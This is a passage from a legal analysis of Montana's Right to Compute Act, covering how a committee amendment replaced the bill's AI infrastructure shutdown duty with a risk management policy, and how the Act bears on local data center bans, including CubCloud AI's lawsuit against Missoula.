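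Deleting "fee" also helps government defend ordinary charges, such as a county's charge for inspecting a data center's wiring, because a court may infer that legislators left fees out on purpose. The deletion does not exempt every charge. An ordinance that imposed a fee of a million dollars a year on each server would still be an ordinance, and it would restrict the use of servers about as effectively as a ban.

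### Tracing the changes to the committee

All these changes probably came from the Senate committee, which made the only amendment in LegiScan's log. Montana strikes through deleted words, but plain-text copies lose the strikethrough. In plain-text copies of the Montana Legislature's amendment, the old shutdown duty therefore runs straight into the policy that replaced it. In plain-text copies of the Legislature's second version of the bill, which was printed after the committee's vote, the deleted words "fee" and "in public health or safety" also appear to still be in the bill.

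The Daily Montanan's report on the Senate floor vote of 28 February, three days after the committee acted, quoted the test without the words on health or safety, which helps to date that deletion. The log is the only evidence for dating the deletion of "fee". PRIA's *Montana SB 212* (2025), an entry on a bill-tracking site, lists another amended version dated 28 March, the day of the final House vote. The log shows no amendment that day, so this version is probably a reprint. The site also gives two vote totals that differ by one from the official roll calls.

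Neither the amendment's text nor the press coverage gives a reason for Zolnikov's request. The clause on federal plans would suit utilities that already answer to federal regulators, and the exclusions would suit software companies, but nothing in the record shows that either group asked for them. In his interview with the Daily Montanan, Zolnikov talked about not favoring "big tech" over open-source AI, but that has little to do with the control of infrastructure such as dams.

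### The shutdown rule in later accounts

The amendment changed the bill's formal title to refer to a risk management policy but left its short title as "Creating the Right to Compute Act and requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". LegiScan and the tracker by Olness and Dietrich still list the bill under that short title. It was misleading even in January, because the introduced version required the ability to take control away from an AI system, not the shutdown of any dam or power plant.

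The old title also appears in other documents. O'Connor's slides show it directly above the enrolled text of section 4, which contains no shutdown rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* (2025), an entry in an international policy tracker, describes the bill as including shutdown provisions and lists it as "under deliberation".

Other accounts describe the duty that the amendment deleted. The March 2025 report by Desroches applied it to a "critical AI system", a term that came from the amendment. After the signing, westernmt.news listed a shutdown mechanism and mandatory annual reviews among the law's safeguards. *Global AI Governance Overview*, from December 2025, combines recognized frameworks, which are in the enrolled text, with annual reviews and fallback mechanisms, which are only in the introduced text. MultiState had correctly explained in April that the amendment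 replaced the shutdown requirement with a policy.

### The ALEC model bill

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) based its model Right to Compute Act on the amended wording. The model contains neither "fee" nor "in public health or safety", and it copies Montana's four examples of compelling interests. Montana's findings cite both property and freedom of expression as sources of the right. The model's findings cite only property, but its operative section refers to both.

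The model legislation omits section 4, along with the definitions of deployer, critical AI and critical infrastructure facility. The R Street Institute's description of it as "essentially identical" to Montana's law is therefore accurate for the right to compute but not for infrastructure. In Montana, the operator of an AI-run dam must at least write a risk management policy if its AI is critical. The model legislation requires nothing of that operator, although it still lists a risk management policy for AI-run facilities as a compelling interest. A state that adopted it could later require such a policy and cite that listing in its defense.

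## Whom the Act binds and its use against local data center rules

The Act covers measures by the legislature, but it is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can pass a law that contradicts it. If the legislature in 2027 required a statewide license to train large AI models, the requirement would probably fail the Act's test, but that would not make it invalid. A judge would first try to reconcile the two laws. If that proved impossible, the newer and more specific law would normally prevail, and a developer challenging the requirement would have to rely on the constitution instead.

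State agencies, counties and cities cannot avoid the Act in this way. Their rules and ordinances rank below a state statute, so a court can refuse to enforce one that fails the Act's test. A 2026 Montana Supreme Court ruling also leaves little doubt that the legislature can dictate a good deal of local zoning. In *Montanans Against Irresponsible Densification, LLC v. State of Montana*, the court rejected a challenge to a package of 2023 housing laws, one of which makes cities of at least 5,000 people allow duplexes wherever they allow single-family houses. The homeowners who sued relied on their rights to public participation and equal protection, so the ruling does not answer every objection a city might raise against the Act.

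Although the Act uses the language of fundamental rights, it mainly limits agencies and local governments. Supporters can still reply that it changes who has to justify a restriction. In Tennessee, challengers of a county ban on data centers argue that the ban has "no rational connection to public health and safety", the language of rational basis review, according to the Beacon Center's *ExoticRidge v. Hawkins County*. A Montana company can use the Act to argue that a county must prove its ban necessary, without first winning a constitutional argument. This gives the company an advantage against a county or city, but it does not prevent the legislature from passing restrictions itself.

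### Does the constitution already protect computing?

If the legislature overrode the Act, a challenger would then rely on the finding that Article II of the state constitution already protects computing. The finding's wording is oddly tentative. The legislature wrote that the guarantees of property and expression "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools.

The leading case on such claims is the Montana Supreme Court's *Wadsworth v. State* (1996). The state's revenue department fired Shannon Wadsworth, a real estate appraiser, in 1990 because he refused to give up private appraisal work in his spare time. The court upheld an $85,000 award. It held that a right is fundamental if it appears in the constitution's Declaration of Rights (Article II) or if other guaranteed rights "would have little meaning" without it. The opportunity to pursue employment met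 the second condition because most people depend on work for food and shelter. The court also treated whether a right is fundamental as a question of law for judges, so the legislature's finding does not settle it.

*Wadsworth* gives the finding some support. Section 3 of Article II lists "acquiring, possessing and protecting property", and the court approved a jury instruction that called these rights fundamental. A ban on owning a computer would affect them. Computing arguably meets the second condition too, because freedom of expression would mean much less to someone who could not use a phone or the internet.

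Later cases make the claim much weaker for businesses. In *Wiser v. State, Dept. of Commerce* (2006), denturists, who make and fit dentures, challenged a rule that their patients needed a dentist's referral for partial dentures. According to the case note in the Montana Code Annotated (2019), the denturists had a fundamental right to pursue their profession but not to practice it free of regulation, and the Montana Supreme Court declined to apply strict scrutiny. The court also held that a ban on commercial sales of medical marijuana affected no fundamental right to employment, health or privacy, and sent that case back for rational basis review, as the Montana Supreme Court (2016) recounted when the dispute returned.

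These decisions suggest that judges ask how much of a protected activity a rule takes away, and that they define the activity rather narrowly. A ban on home computers would probably get strict scrutiny, while a rule about where a company may put a data center probably would not. But the court may be becoming more receptive to claims by businesses. In January 2026 it let Parker Noland challenge a state licensing law (Goldwater Institute, *Montana Entrepreneur Wins Right to Challenge Anti-Competitive Licensing Law*, 2026). The state had ordered him to stop hauling construction debris without a certificate (Caruso, *A win in Montana Supreme Court*, 2026). The ruling allowed his challenge but did not invalidate the law.

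Both a data center's owner and a city that limits data centers to protect its water or air could invoke Section 3. The sentence that protects property begins with "the right to a clean and healthful environment", and the section adds that people who enjoy these rights have "corresponding responsibilities".

The case law matters even while the Act remains in force, because a company must first show an infringement under the limiting reading of the "which infringes" clause. The Montana Supreme Court (2026) followed that order in a March 2026 abortion case, repeating that a law loses its presumption of constitutionality once the challenger shows an infringement of a fundamental right. Under the broader reading, a company could skip this step, and *Wiser* would not be an obstacle.

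### The Act's place in the state code

The legislature put the Act in Title 2, chapter 10, "State agency actions affecting private property". The chapter's older part, the Private Property Assessment Act of 1995, requires agencies to check whether certain proposed actions might take or damage private property in violation of the constitution. According to the Montana Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines* (2011), the 1995 act was meant to create an orderly internal process for this review.

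The Montana Code Annotated's *Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025) lets an owner sue to invalidate an agency action taken without the required assessment and recover attorney fees if the suit succeeds. That would help anyone suing under the Right to Compute Act, which provides for neither lawsuits nor fees. The Act states that chapter 10 applies to it.

The older part's own terms add little to the Act, though. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits "state agency" to the executive branch of state government and "private property" to real property, meaning land, buildings and water rights. These definitions exclude cities and servers. The right to sue also depends on a missing assessment, not on a failure to meet strict scrutiny. The placement might help a landowner if a state environmental agency restricted a data center site, but landowners already had that remedy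 before 2025.

Nor does the chapter heading limit the Act to state agencies, because the Act expressly covers counties, cities and towns.

### A list of prohibitions and a general standard

Zolnikov's 2023 law on cryptocurrency mining took a different approach to local government. Miners run computers that process transactions and earn digital currency in return. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025) bars a city or county from imposing requirements on a mining business that it does not also impose on data centers, or from keeping such a business out of an area zoned for industry. A city or county may prevent mining at home only through existing noise ordinances. Any mining business that operated on or before 2 May 2023 may continue even if the zoning changes.

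A county commissioner can read that list and know what to avoid. The Act covers far more activities, but it sets a standard, and a commissioner may not know how that standard applies to a particular ordinance until a court rules. The Act also has no clause protecting existing businesses.

Together, the two laws can give Bitcoin miners more protection than other data centers. The 2023 law's first prohibition compares a city's treatment of miners with its treatment of data centers, so strict rules for both would satisfy it. But the second prohibition still guarantees miners a place in industrial areas. A city that banned all data centers would therefore have to allow a warehouse of computers mining Bitcoin in its industrial zone, while the operator of a similar warehouse running AI models could rely only on the Act's general standard. This difference could also hurt the city in court, because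 it would have difficulty justifying the exclusion of the AI warehouse while allowing an equally loud mining operation.

### The Broadview data center and Yellowstone County

In August 2025, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a data center on about 5,000 acres near Broadview, in Yellowstone County. Residents worried about water and electricity rates and called on the county to block it. Kassi Solberg, a Broadview resident, told the Missoula Current that the county commissioners suggested a temporary zoning moratorium, and that she collected landowners' signatures for it but the commissioners failed to act on them.

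Solberg then began an initiative to require approval from two-thirds of the county's registered voters for any new or expanded data center (Drew, 2026, *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*). The petition gained more than 7,000 signatures. The threshold is high, since even a unanimous vote would fall short if only 60 percent of registered voters took part.

The commission's chair, Mark Morse, told Vanderby that the county was "between a rock and a hard spot", which Vanderby's report attributes to the Act. But the reported legal case against the initiative rests on the limits of the county's authority. On 7 July 2026, the commissioners voted unanimously to seek a court ruling after a deputy county attorney cited *Treasure County v. Edlund*, a recent case in which the Montana Supreme Court held that a citizens' initiative on wind farms went beyond a county's zoning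 authority. The lawsuit likewise argues that the initiative "exceeds the county's statutory authority", according to KXLF's *Broadview citizens still pursuing to have voters approve data centers*. A court could accept that argument without interpreting the Act.

Solberg called the county's move "Big Government at its most obvious" and said voters, not bureaucrats, should decide. Even if the initiative survived the zoning objection, it would still be hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement of demonstrated necessity, because voters could reject a silent data center that used little water and would not have to give a reason.

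In October the county also sued over a new initiative that would require the county to disclose its employees' communications with the data center industry (Tollefson (2026), in *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*). The Act does not obviously apply to that initiative, because disclosure by the county does not restrict anyone's use of a computer.

Missoula County was bolder under the same Act. In July 2026, its commissioners imposed a one-year moratorium on building or expanding data centers. The Idaho company Krambu had applied to put an AI data center of up to 29 megawatts in an old mill at Bonner, but the plan collapsed days before the vote when the property owner withdrew his support. Such temporary zoning requires an emergency, and the county's resolution cited "potential impacts" such as noise, heat, and the use of water and energy. Planning director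 Karen Hughes said that backup power for a 37-megawatt data center would be equivalent to that of all Missoula households, and that the county still needed to study the issues.

A moratorium with an end date restricts less than a permanent ban, which helps the county argue that it is narrowly tailored. The county's evidence is weaker, because "potential" impacts that officials have yet to study do not obviously show that a moratorium is necessary. Its best reply is that a short pause is the least restrictive way to gather that evidence before someone builds a data center. By late October, the county had presented its study, which pointed to zoning as a way to regulate data centers (Volheim, 2026, *Missoula County presented its data center study*).

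### CubCloud AI's lawsuit against Missoula

Missoula began considering its own restrictions in September (Volheim, 2026, *City of Missoula looking to amend zoning code*). In October, the city council broadened its definition of a data center to close what staff called a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*).

The old rules allowed a data center that occupied less than half of a facility. CubCloud AI, a Missoula company, complied because its computing equipment took up about 20 percent of its space. The new definition depends on how equipment is used, not on floor area, according to *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026), a summary on the Montana business news site MATR. The summary misdates the change to 2025.

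CubCloud sued on 4 November 2026. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that also supported Noland's case, represents the company through the Big Sky Legal Project, which is part of the Frontier Institute, the think tank behind the bill. Fairbanks reported that the company argues the city's rules prevent it from expanding, serve no compelling interest and are not narrowly tailored. Goldwater's Dave Roland said the city "targets data centers because it considers them the wrong type of business".

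City Attorney Ryan Sudbury said the city would defend the ordinance if served with the lawsuit. MATR reported that the city had not responded as of 10 November, so its legal arguments were still unknown.

It is also unclear how complete the ban is, which could decide the case. Fairbanks writes that the change blocks data center development within the city limits. But MATR reports that council member Kristen Jordan is preparing a two-year moratorium on data centers in heavy industrial zones, which would make little sense if the city already banned them there. O'Neil (2026), in *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana*, writes that the restrictions define what a data center is and limit where one may go, which would fit either account.

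### Does zoning restrict the use of computers?

The Act applies only to measures that restrict the "common or intended use" of computational resources. Missoula could argue that zoning governs land, and that CubCloud may use its servers for any lawful purpose wherever the city allows them. This argument works well for a limit on building height, which applies to data centers and other buildings alike.

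It works less well for the October ordinance. The Act's definition of computational resources includes "infrastructure", and data centers commonly run servers. The city also defined data centers by their equipment, so computing triggers the restriction. If two buildings made the same noise and used the same amount of power, the city might exclude only the one full of servers.

The Act's list of compelling interests is even better evidence. It includes preventing data center nuisances, which the legislature would have had little reason to list if rules about data center buildings never had to pass the test. The city could argue that this example refers to orders against a particular noisy facility, not to zoning. But a ban on a whole data center restricts computing more directly than an order to quiet a cooling fan, so it would be strange if the Act covered the order and not the ban. A court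 should probably find that the ordinance restricts a common use.

The city would have a better chance with the limiting reading of the "which infringes" clause. It could then compare CubCloud to the denturists in *Wiser*, who could still practice their profession under a rule they disliked. The comparison is weaker if CubCloud has nowhere to grow. The county's moratorium runs until July 2027, so CubCloud may not be able to move just outside the city limits.

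### Is a citywide ban narrowly tailored?

Missoula can cite the nuisance example to show the importance of controlling noise, and the word "prevent" means the city can act before the noise disturbs neighbors. Concerns about electricity rates or water supply fit the example less easily, because heavy demand on a shared utility is not usually a common law nuisance. For those concerns, the city would have to persuade the court that an interest the Act does not list is of the highest order.

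A ban on every data center in the city would probably still fail. Limits on decibels at the property line, rules for backup generators and a minimum distance from houses would deal with noise directly. A cap on electrical load would allow a small server room but not a 29-megawatt facility. The city would need to show that such measures do not work and explain why a quiet data center in an industrial district is a nuisance.

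The ordinance could cover CubCloud without being too broad, contrary to Roland's argument. Floor area is a poor measure of nuisance because servers filling a fifth of a huge warehouse can be louder than servers filling a small office. The city therefore had a good reason to replace the 50 percent rule. The important facts are how much noise CubCloud's servers make, how much power they use and how much more equipment the company wants to install.

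Missoula has a much stronger case if the ordinance still allows data centers in heavy industrial zones. Keeping loud equipment away from homes is one of the oldest purposes of zoning, and a rule that leaves suitable land open looks tailored to that purpose. Jordan's proposed moratorium would close those zones for two years, which would take away the city's best defense.
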